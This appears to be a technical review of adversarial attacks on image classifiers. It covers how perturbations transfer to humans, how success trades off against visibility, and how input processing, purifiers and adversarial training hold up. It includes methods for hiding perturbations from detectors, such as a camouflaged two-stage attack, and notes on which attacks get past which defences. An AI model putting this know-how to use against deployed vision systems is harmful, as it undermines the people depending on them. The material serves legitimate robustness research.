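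Thirty-eight people viewed images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns followed each image, and the person then pressed one of two buttons. As a control for poor image quality, some images carried the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation changed the answers of two networks outside the ensemble on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright version fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

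| Pair of classes | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The 2023 paper's first experiment is this same experiment, so the paper does not replicate it. Veerabadran and colleagues report that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the perturbed images than for the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from the perturbation covering up useful parts of the image. When 50 other people classified the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls.

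Another condition in the original experiment is harder to explain this way. Elsayed and colleagues showed people an image of something in neither class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes with a limit of 40. Both answers were wrong, yet people chose the class favoured by the perturbation more than half the time for all three pairs.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time pressure and reduced the limit to between 2 and 16. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In three experiments with 389 to 396 people each, the choices leaned in the direction that the networks predicted:

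- When one version of a cat photograph was perturbed to look more cat-like to networks and the other less so, the lean was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance.
- When the photograph showed something else and the comparison was a mirrored perturbation, it was 5 to 7 points.
- When the two versions were perturbed towards different wrong classes, such as cat and truck, it was also 5 to 7 points.

The cat-and-truck design is the most convincing because people saw the same pair of images under both questions, and their answers changed with the question. Someone who was picking the more distorted or sharper image would have chosen the same image both times.

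The effect is real but small. With a limit of 2, people in that experiment chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Even with a limit of 16, people made few mistakes when asked directly what a single image showed, so the perturbations had not made one object look like another.

Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the retinal layer was important for transfer to people, but the later experiments found no strong benefit from it. The surrogate's architecture mattered in a direct comparison, where 396 people chose between perturbations from vision transformers and from convolutional networks. They clearly preferred the transformers' versions as examples of the intended class. Those versions contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges,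 although the correlation was weak (0.16).

Other studies asked people to match adversarial images to the labels machines gave them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people could anticipate those labels for many kinds of image, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this shows. Its reanalysis found that people agreed only weakly with the machines, and that agreement varied widely across people and images. In five further experiments, agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. People seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour. This objection applies less to the paired photographs of Veerabadran and colleagues, which show the same scene and differ only in a faint perturbation.

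Effects are much larger when the surrogate has been adversarially trained. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with an L2 norm of 30, changed about 90% of answers. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had very little effect. In a targeted test, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance, while blending in a real photograph of that animal to the same extent had almost no effect. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

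These perturbations are large by the standards of transfer attacks. A norm of 30 over 150,528 values is an RMS change of about 20 grey levels, while an L∞ limit of 16 allows an RMS change of at most 16. But random changes of the same norm don't change people's answers, so the pattern matters as well as the size. One likely reason is that the mostly low-frequency perturbations from adversarially trained networks can form shapes that people recognise.

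Smaller limits can also change what people see if the images are tiny. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people and GPT-4 labelled 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that a strongly defended network had misclassified under attack with a limit of 8. The people got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than on the clean versions. The study counted 727 of the images as invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so these cases hardly count as failures of the network. The exact count is uncertain because all three people were members of the research team.

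Adversarial training nevertheless doesn't guarantee that a network and a person will classify images alike. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, people needed a perturbation roughly twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the broader case stated in its title. It collected two-choice judgements from 64 people on 1,008 images.

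## How transfer and visibility trade off

Because only part of a perturbation works on the victim model, attackers tend to need a more visible change for an attack to transfer, but how much more visible varies a lot between attacks. Zhao and colleagues measured this for PGD and 23 transfer attacks. They ran each attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an L∞ limit of 16 and scored the results for success and similarity to the originals.

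### Twenty-four attacks under one limit

ResNet-50 was the surrogate for most of the attacks. Five of them used generators, networks trained to output a perturbation for any image in a single pass, and the published settings list ResNet-152 as the surrogate for four of these. DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, the two victim models in the table below, classified every clean photograph correctly, so their success rates don't include any images they would have misclassified without an attack.

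| Attack | DenseNet-121 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 43.6 | 28.11 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7 | 55.8 | 24.85 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 48 |
| Variance tuning | 95.4 | 67.1 | 27.26 | 0.693 | 0.200 | 52 |
| DI | 99.0 | 69.8 | 27.99 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 |
| Activation attack | 61.8 | 43.5 | 26.61 | 0.665 | 0.246 | 71 |
| NAA | 96.7 | 85.0 | 26.63 | 0.653 | 0.207 | 109 |
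| RFA, lightly robust surrogate | 99.1 | 89.2 | 27.11 | 0.720 | 0.185 | 70 |
| RFA, strongly robust surrogate | 77.7 | 81.1 | 24.54 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60 |
| GAPF (generator) | 99.6 | 99.2 | 25.42 | 0.641 | 0.250 | 215 |
| CDA (generator) | 99.2 | 97.8 | 24.20 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

Two of these attacks alter the surrogate's hidden features. The activation attack pushes them towards the features of an image from another class, and NAA disrupts the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision. RFA takes its gradients from a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained either lightly, using perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.1, or strongly, using an L∞ limit of 8.

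PGD's images stayed closest to the originals on every measure except SSIM, where both versions of RFA did better. CDA's images were among the furthest from the originals. Their PSNR is only 0.15 dB above the lowest value possible under the limit of 16, so CDA must change nearly every pixel value by almost that much.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that likeness to the original correlates negatively with transfer. The correlation is fairly weak, though, and much of it comes from the five generators. Across all 25 rows of their full results (RFA has two), success on Inception-v3 has a correlation of −0.46 with PSNR and 0.22 with LPIPS. Without the generators, the correlations are −0.21 and −0.19. Because a lower LPIPS means a closer likeness, a trade-off would make the second correlation positive.

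DI is the clearest exception to the trend. Compared with PGD, it gained 19 points on DenseNet-121 and 26 on Inception-v3, while its PSNR fell by 0.12 dB and its LPIPS rose by 0.001. RFA with the lightly robust surrogate gained 46 points on Inception-v3, while its LPIPS rose by 0.010. The activation attack was more visible than PGD on all five measures but transferred worse to DenseNet-121 and no better to Inception-v3.

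The trade-off is much stronger when an attacker keeps the same attack and changes the limit. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8, PGD's LPIPS fell from 0.175 to 0.058, and its success rate fell from 79.6% to 53.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 43.6% to 28.0% on Inception-v3. Every other attack also became less visible on all five measures and less successful on all the undefended victims.

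### Momentum or step size?

MI-FGSM improved transfer less than DI and reduced image quality much more. Momentum may be part of the reason, since it tends to carry pixel values to the edge of the bound, but the two attacks also ran for different lengths of time. MI-FGSM took ten steps with one gradient each, while DI took 50 steps with five altered copies per step, or 250 gradients per image. The published settings don't include the step sizes or the number of steps for PGD.

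Step size affects visibility even without momentum. If the limit is 16, a pixel value reaches it after ten steps of 1.6 in the same direction, but after only five steps of 3.2, so an attack with larger steps usually produces a larger perturbation.

PSNR gives a rough idea of how much of the limit each attack used, because it converts directly into a root-mean-square change:

| Attack | Share of the limit used, limit 8 | Share of the limit used, limit 16 |
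|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66% | 63% |
| MI-FGSM | 79% | 91% |
| NI-FGSM | 80% | 80% |

NI-FGSM adds a look-ahead to MI-FGSM, and the two gave almost identical results at a limit of 8. If the steps grow in proportion to the limit, the share should stay about the same, as it did for NI-FGSM. For MI-FGSM it jumped to 91%, which suggests that something else changed between its two runs, perhaps the step size. Its PSNR of 24.85 dB therefore probably overstates how much momentum increases visibility.

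The LPIPS results are more consistent. All three momentum attacks in the study scored between 0.290 and 0.303 at a limit of 16, well above PGD's 0.175. The size of the perturbations doesn't fully explain this gap, because IAA, which modifies the surrogate's activation functions and skip connections, had nearly the same PSNR as NI-FGSM (26.48 against 26.03 dB) but a lower LPIPS (0.205 against 0.300). The momentum attacks therefore seem to produce both a larger change and a pattern that raises LPIPS. To isolate the effect of momentum, a researcher could run MI-FGSM with its decay factor set to zero, without changing the steps.

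DI adds little visibility in this comparison, but that may not hold in other studies. Zhao and colleagues note that combining attacks makes the images less stealthy. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DI runs on top of MI-FGSM, a momentum attack, so its perturbations would probably be about as visible as those of MI-FGSM.

### Where the measures disagree

DI's FID is 66, almost twice PGD's 34, although the two attacks score nearly the same on the other four measures. This is likely because FID depends on the features of Inception-v3, which is also one of the victim models. An attack that transfers well to Inception-v3 has to change that network's features, which can raise the FID whether or not a person would notice the perturbation.

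The rest of the results fit this explanation. Among the 20 rows without generators, FID correlates at 0.65 with success on Inception-v3, far more strongly than PSNR or LPIPS does. FID partly measures transfer itself, so it is a poor measure of how visible a transfer attack is. The same concern applies in principle to LPIPS, because Zhao and colleagues computed it with the features of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. However, DI's large gain in transfer hardly affected its LPIPS.

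Another reason for CDA's FID of 1,099 is that generators tend to add much the same pattern to every image, which shifts the average features of the whole set. Perturbations that differ from image to image partly cancel out in that average.

The SSIM and PSNR rankings differ most for RFA with the strongly robust surrogate, which was the least visible of all 25 rows by SSIM but the second most visible by PSNR. Its perturbations are large but smooth, so they leave the fine structure of the image mostly intact.

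### What the human judges compared

Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples which of two perturbed images had the higher visual quality, or whether the two were similar. For each of ten photographs, they made 276 pairs with different attacks and 24 pairs with the same attack on both images, for 3,000 pairs in all.

The students rated the generators' images worst, as the measures did. They also found attacks of the same type more alike than attacks of different types. The students ranked perturbed images against each other, so their ratings don't show how often a viewer would notice that a single image had changed. Ten photographs are also too few to separate attacks as close as DI and PGD.

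A perturbation that people overlook may still be easy for a machine to recognise. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image. It was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance, and it identified the generator-based attacks perfectly. The victim model's wrong answers can also reveal which attack was used, since CDA made the model label almost every image "harp".

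### Frequency-domain attacks

Attackers often manipulate image frequencies to try to get more transfer for the same visibility. The evidence on whether this works is harder to use than Zhao and colleagues' evidence because each study sets its limit differently.

Kouni and colleagues report that their Gabor-frame attack beats AutoAttack and a Fourier attack on both success rate and SSIM. The success rates are averages over many pairs of networks, but the SSIM values come from a few example images. Kouni and colleagues describe the SSIM advantage as mild on the examples for ordinary networks.

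The Gabor attack's limit can allow larger pixel changes than the baselines' limits, and if the extra change is smooth, it may barely lower SSIM, as with RFA. Average PSNR and LPIPS over the test images would be better evidence of the attack's visibility.

Wang, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested just-noticeable-difference (JND) limits. They compared image quality at matched average success rates, although the rates matched only for their particular mix of ordinary and adversarially trained victim models.

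Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, tried to hide a perturbation from automatic checks as well as from people. Their "camouflaged adversarial attack" relies on the fact that most image systems shrink and compress a picture before classifying it, which removes much of its fine detail. The attack has two stages:

1. A generator learns a mostly low-frequency attack pattern. During training, the images pass through random scaling and JPEG compression, so the generator learns patterns that survive both.
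2. For each image, 100 further steps add a mostly high-frequency camouflage pattern. This brings the surrogate's features back towards those of the clean image, but only until scaling and compression strip the camouflage away.

A checker that examines the full-size image should therefore get the correct label, while the victim model receives the shrunken version and misclassifies it. In the main version of the attack, clipping keeps the image with both patterns added within 16 of the original. A second version skips clipping in the second stage and can exceed that limit.

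After scaling and compression, the attack fooled eight "robust" networks 96.3% of the time on average, 13.5 percentage points more than the best competing attack. Only four of the eight had adversarial training. Before scaling and compression, adversarially trained networks correctly labeled about 84% of the images, and ordinary networks about 63%. A detector of adversarial images failed to flag 89.2% of the attack's images, roughly four times the rate for the other attacks.

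The camouflage reduces success slightly. With the generator alone, average success was 92.8%, and only 7.2% of images kept the correct label before preprocessing. Ten camouflage steps lowered average success to 91.6% and raised the share of images that kept the correct label before preprocessing to 37.2%.

Zou and colleagues judge their images comparable in PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to those of other strong transfer attacks, such as block shuffle and rotation, and worse than those of attacks designed to be invisible, such as SSAH and AdvDrop. The camouflage therefore makes the attack harder for machines to detect but no less visible to people. The attacks designed for invisibility did well on their surrogate models but transferred poorly, which fits the general trade-off between transfer and visibility.

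The 96.3% is also not quite comparable with the competing attacks' success rates, because Zou and colleagues counted errors on preprocessed images for their own attack and on unprocessed images for the others. Scaling and compression can cause a few errors by themselves, and the error rate on clean images after the same preprocessing would show how many.

Because of these differences, a success rate or quality score from one study can't be set directly against one from another:

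| Study | Limit on the perturbation | When an attack counts as successful | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 16 per pixel value | The victim misreads the perturbed image | Five measures and a user study |
| Kouni and colleagues | An ellipsoid with the same volume as a pixel limit of 4, 8 or 16 | The victim misreads the perturbed image | SSIM of example images |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | A multiple of the JND for each DCT coefficient | The victim misreads the perturbed image | Quality compared at matched average success |
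| Zou and colleagues | 16 per pixel value before preprocessing | The victim misreads the image after scaling and compression | PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS |

### A study that found almost no relation

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report in the preprint *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that the success of attacks on medical images was almost unrelated to their visibility. They tested 3,500 configurations, using four sets of medical images, seven networks, seven attacks and five L∞ limits from 2 to 32. Across all configurations, the success rate had a correlation of −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with the L2 norm of the perturbation. The quality measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87 between SSIM and PSNR.

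Their success rates barely changed when the limit rose from 2 to 32, staying between 75.5% and 79.0% on other convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on other transformers. This is odd, because a limit of 32 allows every pixel value to change sixteen times as much.

Clean error is the most likely explanation. Curl and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images. ImageNet's labels are for everyday objects and animals, so these networks had no way to learn the difference between types of skin lesion, for example. Random guessing is wrong 86% of the time with seven equally common classes and 80% of the time with five. Curl and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success but don't report the error rate on clean images.

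If a victim model's clean error were 78%, for example, a success rate of 79% would mean that the perturbations fooled it on only about 5% of the images it otherwise classified correctly. Changing the limit would then have little effect on the success rate, because clean errors would make up nearly all of it.

Six of the seven attacks had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4% on networks other than the surrogate. These six include FGSM and variance tuning, whose average success rates differ by 26 points in the 2026 benchmark. Such similar rates also suggest that many of the counted successes were clean errors, which the networks would make without any perturbation.

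The seventh attack reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from every network in the family the victims came from. Those included the victim's own gradients, so it wasn't strictly a transfer attack.

Pooling the configurations can also hide a real effect. Suppose that raising the limit increases success from 90% to 98% on an easy victim and from 10% to 18% on a hard one. Success rises by 8 points on both, but the correlation between limit and success over all four results is only 0.10, because the difference between the victims is much larger than the effect of the limit.

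The preprint therefore doesn't contradict the results of Zhao and colleagues, who used only photographs that their convolutional victim models classified correctly and saw success fall whenever they lowered the limit. The preprint's recommendation to report quality measures alongside success is still sound, because two attacks with the same success rate can look very different.

### What the smallest perturbations show

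Some attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate instead of using a fixed limit. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà et al., 2025) cites earlier evidence that such perturbations transfer poorly. These attacks stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, whereas an attack with a fixed limit keeps going, which makes its perturbation more visible and more likely to transfer.

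HORNET tries to recover some of the lost image quality by querying the victim model. It runs an ordinary attack on the surrogate, submits the result to the victim, and doubles the perturbation limit until the victim misclassifies the image. It then searches between the last failure and the first success. Suppose an image fails to fool the victim at limits of 2, 4 and 8 but succeeds at 16. HORNET tries 12, which works, then 10, which doesn't, then 11, which does. After seven queries, the smallest successful whole-number limit it has found is 11.

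Because of these queries, HORNET is not a pure transfer attack, but its search is useful for measuring one. In a robustness test, the researcher has the victim network and can find the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on each image. This shows how much of a standard limit of 16 the attack needed. An average doesn't show how images differ, and some may change label at a limit of 3 while others keep theirs even at 16. The search assumes that an image that fools the victim at one limit will also fool it at a larger one, which is usually but not always true.

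HORNET minimises a norm, but a researcher who cares about appearance could use the same search and keep the successful image with the lowest LPIPS.

### Comparing attacks at equal visibility

A single limit is convenient, but it rewards attacks that use more of it. A fairer comparison finds out how well each attack transfers when the images look equally different from the originals:

1. Choose photographs that every victim classifies correctly when clean, and give each attack enough steps to converge. Report the number of gradients per image.
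2. Run each attack from the beginning at several limits, such as 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16. Shrinking a finished perturbation isn't equivalent, because an iterative attack might have chosen a different pattern under the smaller limit.
3. Average LPIPS over all the perturbed images at each limit, including those that failed to fool the victim. If the average covered only the successes, each attack would have a score for a different set of photographs.
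4. Plot success against LPIPS for each attack and compare the curves at the same LPIPS.
5. Repeat the comparison with PSNR or SSIM. If the order changes, ask people to compare images from the attacks in question.

Zhao and colleagues tested limits of 8 and 16, which allows a rough comparison at equal visibility. The table below uses an LPIPS of 0.175, which is PGD's value at a limit of 16. The other attacks' success rates at that level are estimates, interpolated linearly between their results at the two limits.

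| Attack | DenseNet-121, limit 16 (%) | DenseNet-121, LPIPS 0.175 (%) | Inception-v3, limit 16 (%) | Inception-v3, LPIPS 0.175 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80 | 80 | 44 | 44 |
| MI-FGSM | 86 | 74 | 56 | 46 |
| Variance tuning | 95 | 92 | 67 | 62 |
| DI | 99 | 99 | 70 | 70 |
| NAA | 97 | 93 | 85 | 79 |
| RFA, lightly robust surrogate | 99 | 98 | 89 | 88 |
| GAPF | 100 | 97 | 99 | 75 |
| CDA | 99 | 62 | 98 | 54 |

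At equal LPIPS, MI-FGSM's lead over PGD shrinks from 12 points to about two on Inception-v3, and MI-FGSM falls behind PGD on DenseNet-121. CDA drops from second place to sixth on Inception-v3, behind DI. CDA's high success at a limit of 16 depends heavily on perturbation size; at a limit of 8, it fooled Inception-v3 on only 34.4% of images. DI and RFA with the lightly robust surrogate keep almost all their success.

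Matching the attacks on PSNR instead of LPIPS ranks them in the same order on both victim models. Matching on SSIM moves GAPF slightly ahead of NAA on Inception-v3, but the large changes remain.

These estimates come from a straight line between two points for each attack. Success usually rises quickly and then levels off, so the line may understate it between the two limits. The error could be largest for CDA and GAPF, whose success on Inception-v3 changes most between those limits. The six-point gap between MI-FGSM and PGD on DenseNet-121 is small enough that it might disappear if the full curves were measured. DI also used far more gradients than MI-FGSM, so the table compares attacks at equal visibility but not with equal computation.

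Perturbations matched for visibility can still be noticeable. PGD's PSNR at this level is about 28 dB, and even at a limit of 8 no attack reached 34 dB, well below the 40 dB rule of thumb for invisible changes. To find out which attack transfers best when people can't see the change, researchers would have to extend the curves down to limits of about 2, where PGD and the strongest transfer attacks may rank differently.

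## What each defence stops

Most of the victim networks discussed so far had no defence. An owner who expects attacks can alter each incoming image, pass it through a model that tries to remove perturbations (purification), or train the network to resist them. These defences usually lower accuracy on clean images, so a large part of an attack's apparent success can come from images the network would have misclassified anyway.

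Zhao and colleagues also ran their attacks against defended networks, with an L∞ limit of 16. They published each defence's clean accuracy, so the success rates can be corrected with the formula from the first section. All figures below are percentages. The number in brackets is the corrected success rate, which counts only images that the defended network classified correctly before the attack.

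| Defence | Clean error | PGD | DI | CDA | RFA, strongly robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 10.9 | 100.0 (100) | 100.0 (100) | 97.6 (97) | 81.7 (79) |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.9 | 98.2 (98) | 100.0 (100) | 98.3 (98) | 77.5 (76) |
| NRP | 9.8 | 78.9 (77) | 81.4 (79) | 3.9 (none) | 21.0 (12) |
| DiffPure | 8.3 | 13.1 (5) | 16.1 (9) | 62.0 (59) | 69.4 (67) |
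| Adversarial training, L∞ limit of 8 | 22.2 | 22.1 (none) | 22.9 (1) | 26.0 (5) | 62.0 (51) |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit of 3 | 23.0 | 61.2 (50) | 62.3 (51) | 73.2 (65) | 87.3 (84) |
| PubDef | 4.6 | 48.7 (46) | 85.5 (85) | 98.1 (98) | 62.7 (61) |

Four ordinary convolutional networks had correctly classified the clean version of every photograph used here. The photographs are therefore easier than average, and the defended networks would make more errors on a typical selection.

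### Input processing

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With two bits, the setting in the table, there are four levels, 85 apart. If a perturbation raises pixel values by 16, most rounded values stay the same, but about 19% cross a rounding boundary and rise by 85. The average change is still about 16, so a smooth perturbation can survive across a textured region. Rounding does not selectively remove high or low frequencies.

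JPEG compression generally removes fine patterns more readily than coarse ones. It rounds each DCT coefficient to a multiple of a step, and the steps are generally larger for finer patterns. At quality 20, on a scale from 1 to 100, the standard table for brightness has a step of 40 for the lowest-frequency coefficient and 248 for the highest. If each pixel can change by at most 16, an attacker can move the lowest coefficient by up to 128, which survives the rounding. The highest can move by at most about 105, even if other coefficients change with it. This is less than half its step, so if it started near zero, it rounds back to zero.

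Random resizing and padding changes where each pattern falls on the network's filters and slightly blurs the finest patterns, but leaves broad ones almost unchanged. DI applies the same kind of transformation while it computes the perturbation, and Zhao and colleagues used the same range of sizes for the attack and the defence. DI's perturbations were therefore already computed to work under this defence.

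The success rates near 100% in the table probably exaggerate how weak these defences are against transfer. Zhao and colleagues do not name the network they defended, but it is very likely ResNet-50, the surrogate itself. PGD fooled undefended DenseNet-121 on only 79.6% of images, so it would be strange if the same perturbations, after a defence had altered them, fooled any network other than the surrogate on 100%.

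Attacks that did not use the ordinary ResNet-50 as their surrogate support this explanation. A generator called GAP, trained against ResNet-152, succeeded on 83.5% to 87.0% of images against the three input-processing defences, about the same as on undefended DenseNet-121 (82.1%) and VGG-19 (87.4%). These genuine transfer results suggest that input processing gives little protection at this limit.

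Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, tested input processing with a smaller L∞ limit of 8. They used 100 ImageNet classes, ten attacks and six network designs. Without a defence, the networks averaged 80.8% accuracy on clean images and 39.1% under attack. JPEG at quality 20 raised accuracy under attack to 47.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 65.8%. Random resizing raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by two. Bit-depth reduction lowered both, to 52.7% on clean images and 36.0% under attack.

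The same six designs served as both surrogates and victims. If the undefended copies were the same networks, one surrogate-victim pair in six was a white-box attack except for the processing, so these figures may also understate the protection against transfer.

### NRP and DiffPure

The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a network trained to turn perturbed images back into clean ones. Training compares its output with the clean image in both pixel values and network features. The training perturbations come from an attack on features, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as semantic, low-frequency patterns.

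DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the model restores the photograph without it.

The two purifiers, NRP and DiffPure, stopped different attacks. CDA, which makes smooth patterns with a generator, succeeded on 3.9% of images behind NRP and 62.0% behind DiffPure. DI, whose perturbations contain more fine noise, succeeded on 81.4% behind NRP and 16.1% behind DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what each purifier learned to remove. NRP was trained on patterns that resembled CDA's, while DiffPure was built around fine random noise.

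A simplified calculation shows why DiffPure might leave smooth patterns in place. Gaussian noise adds equally to all DCT coefficients, but photographs have much larger coefficients at low frequencies than at high ones. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 60, while a photograph's coefficients have one of 400 at a low frequency and 5 at a high frequency. The best linear denoiser multiplies each noisy coefficient by

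$$\frac{\text{image variance}}{\text{image variance}+\text{noise variance}}$$

This linear filter keeps about 98% of the low-frequency coefficient and less than 1% of the high-frequency one, and it scales any perturbation in those coefficients by the same factors. A diffusion model is not linear, but it also has to rely on what photographs usually contain, and broad changes in brightness or colour are common in them.

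Perturbation size does not explain DiffPure's failures. CDA, MI-FGSM, BIA (a generator) and the strongly robust version of RFA all had PSNRs between 24.2 and 24.9 dB, so their perturbations were almost equally large. With DiffPure in place, CDA and RFA succeeded on more than 60% of images, but MI-FGSM and BIA succeeded on only about 20%. BIA's result shows that DiffPure can remove much of the perturbation some generators add.

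The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests smoothness in a more controlled way. Their TI attack is MI-FGSM with a blurred gradient, and the two were equally successful on undefended VGG-16. Against DiffPure, TI succeeded on 32.3% of images and MI-FGSM on 13.3%. Blurring made little difference against NRP, where TI succeeded on 56.6% and MI-FGSM on 58.5%.

Smoothness alone is therefore not enough for NRP to remove a perturbation. The benchmark's cross-domain generator attack, which appears to be CDA under another name, succeeded on 70.8% of images purified by NRP and 32.5% of those purified by DiffPure, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. The generators may have been trained with different images or surrogates, and so produced different patterns. The networks that classified the purified images may also have differed.

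In both studies, DiffPure was weaker against the cross-domain generator than against DI. The evidence that NRP stops smooth patterns is less consistent, and NRP may work only when a perturbation closely resembles those it was trained on.

NRP's 3.9% is also lower than its clean error of 9.8%, so the formula's assumption that perturbations never correct a network's mistakes fails here. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two other generators, GAP and BIA, also scored below the clean error, at 2.0% and 2.6%. Perhaps NRP damages some clean images because it learned to find a perturbation in every image.

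In the 2026 benchmark, the success rate of attacks on models defended by DiffPure ranged from 8.4% for YAILA, which uses the surrogate's hidden features, to 88.9% for OPS. I-FGSM was almost as weak as YAILA, at 8.7%. Wang and colleagues don't report the defences' accuracy on clean images, but DiffPure's clean error is unlikely to be much above 8.4%. Even with a clean error of 8.4%, OPS would have a corrected rate of about 88%. Testing DiffPure with only weak attacks would therefore make it look far safer than it is.

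DiffPure is also slow. Yu and colleagues found that it took 289 seconds to process a batch of ImageNet photographs on one graphics card, compared with 1.8 seconds for NRP and 0.05 seconds for JPEG compression. These times don't include training the purifiers. The purifier must also suit the images. On CIFAR-100, DiffPure reduced clean accuracy from 74.3% to 47.8% because Yu and colleagues had to use a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

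### Adversarial training

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a network adversarially trained with an L∞ limit of 8 misclassified 22.2% of clean images and 22.1% of PGD images, so PGD added no errors. After correction for errors on clean images, the rate was 0.9% for DI and 4.9% for CDA.

The corrected rate rose to 51.2% when RFA used a surrogate that had been adversarially trained with the same limit. RFA's perturbations are large and smooth, so this result fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks remain relatively vulnerable at low frequencies. The attack limit of 16 was also twice the limit used in training.

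Adversarial training with an L2 limit of 3 gave much less protection, probably because its training perturbations were small. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a norm of 3 is a root-mean-square change of about 2 grey levels, while PGD's perturbations in the same study averaged about 10. An L∞ limit of 8 allows every value to change by up to 8, which is much closer to the perturbations used in the test.

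Djilani and colleagues tested nine leading robust networks from the RobustBench ranking with an L∞ limit of 4. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's prediction, so the network's existing mistakes did not automatically count. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary adversarial training, every pure transfer attack succeeded on less than 3% of images. The highest rates were 2.9% for LGV, which attacks a series of networks made by training the surrogate further, and 2.8% for TI.

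On four larger networks with more elaborate adversarial training, no transfer attack succeeded on more than 1.2% of images. The white-box AutoAttack still succeeded on 26% to 28%, and Square, an attack that queries the victim, succeeded on about 9%. Small perturbations can therefore still fool these networks, but those made on ordinary surrogates rarely did.

Robustness to white-box attacks did not always predict robustness to transfer attacks. The network ranked second against AutoAttack did worse against several transfer attacks than much older networks with plain adversarial training. That network combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary part responds to perturbations made with ordinary surrogates.

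Some newer attacks do better at larger limits. In the 2026 benchmark, most attacks on the adversarially trained network had success rates of 40% to 50%, but OPS reached 60.9%. The lowest rate was 38.4%, so the network probably misclassifies about 38% of images even without an attack. If so, OPS fooled it on about 37% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Djilani and colleagues' low rates therefore may not hold for stronger attacks with four times the limit.

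In the 100-class test, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images from 80.8% to 57.3%. Training took 39.4 hours instead of 5.5, because the procedure has to compute new perturbations throughout. The trained network classified images as fast as an ordinary one.

### Training specifically against transfer attacks

PubDef trains a network on perturbations computed on publicly available networks. Its designers selected 24 of these, including convolutional networks and transformers, because they assumed attackers would use similar surrogates. The method does not target a particular frequency band. It should make the trained network more resistant to whatever patterns the selected networks produce, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure the trained network's response by frequency.

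PubDef misclassified few clean images in the test, but the attacks succeeded more often against it than against undefended Inception-v3 (48.7% versus 43.6% for PGD, 85.5% versus 69.8% for DI, and 98.1% versus 97.8% for CDA). The test was harsher than PubDef's own, which limited perturbations to 4 rather than 16. The results show that PubDef's protection does not extend to perturbations four times as large, but they don't measure how well it works at its intended limit.

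Yu and colleagues' trigger activation adds one fixed pattern, the trigger $\tau$, to every image before classification. The network is trained without adversarial perturbations, and learns to classify $x+\tau$ correctly but to guess at random on $x$ alone. Removing the trigger therefore quickly raises the network's loss, but an attacker who works on an ordinary surrogate has no reason to perturb images in that direction.

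Yu and colleagues support the method with a straight-line approximation. Random guessing among $C$ labels has a loss of $\ln C$, and a well-trained network has a loss near zero on triggered images. If the trigger changes each pixel value by $\varepsilon_t$, a perturbation with a limit of $\varepsilon$ can undo at most the fraction $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_t$ of it, which gives

$$\text{average loss under attack}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_t}\ln C$$

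With 100 labels, a trigger of 64 grey levels and a perturbation limit of 8, the bound is a loss of 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of 56% for the correct label.

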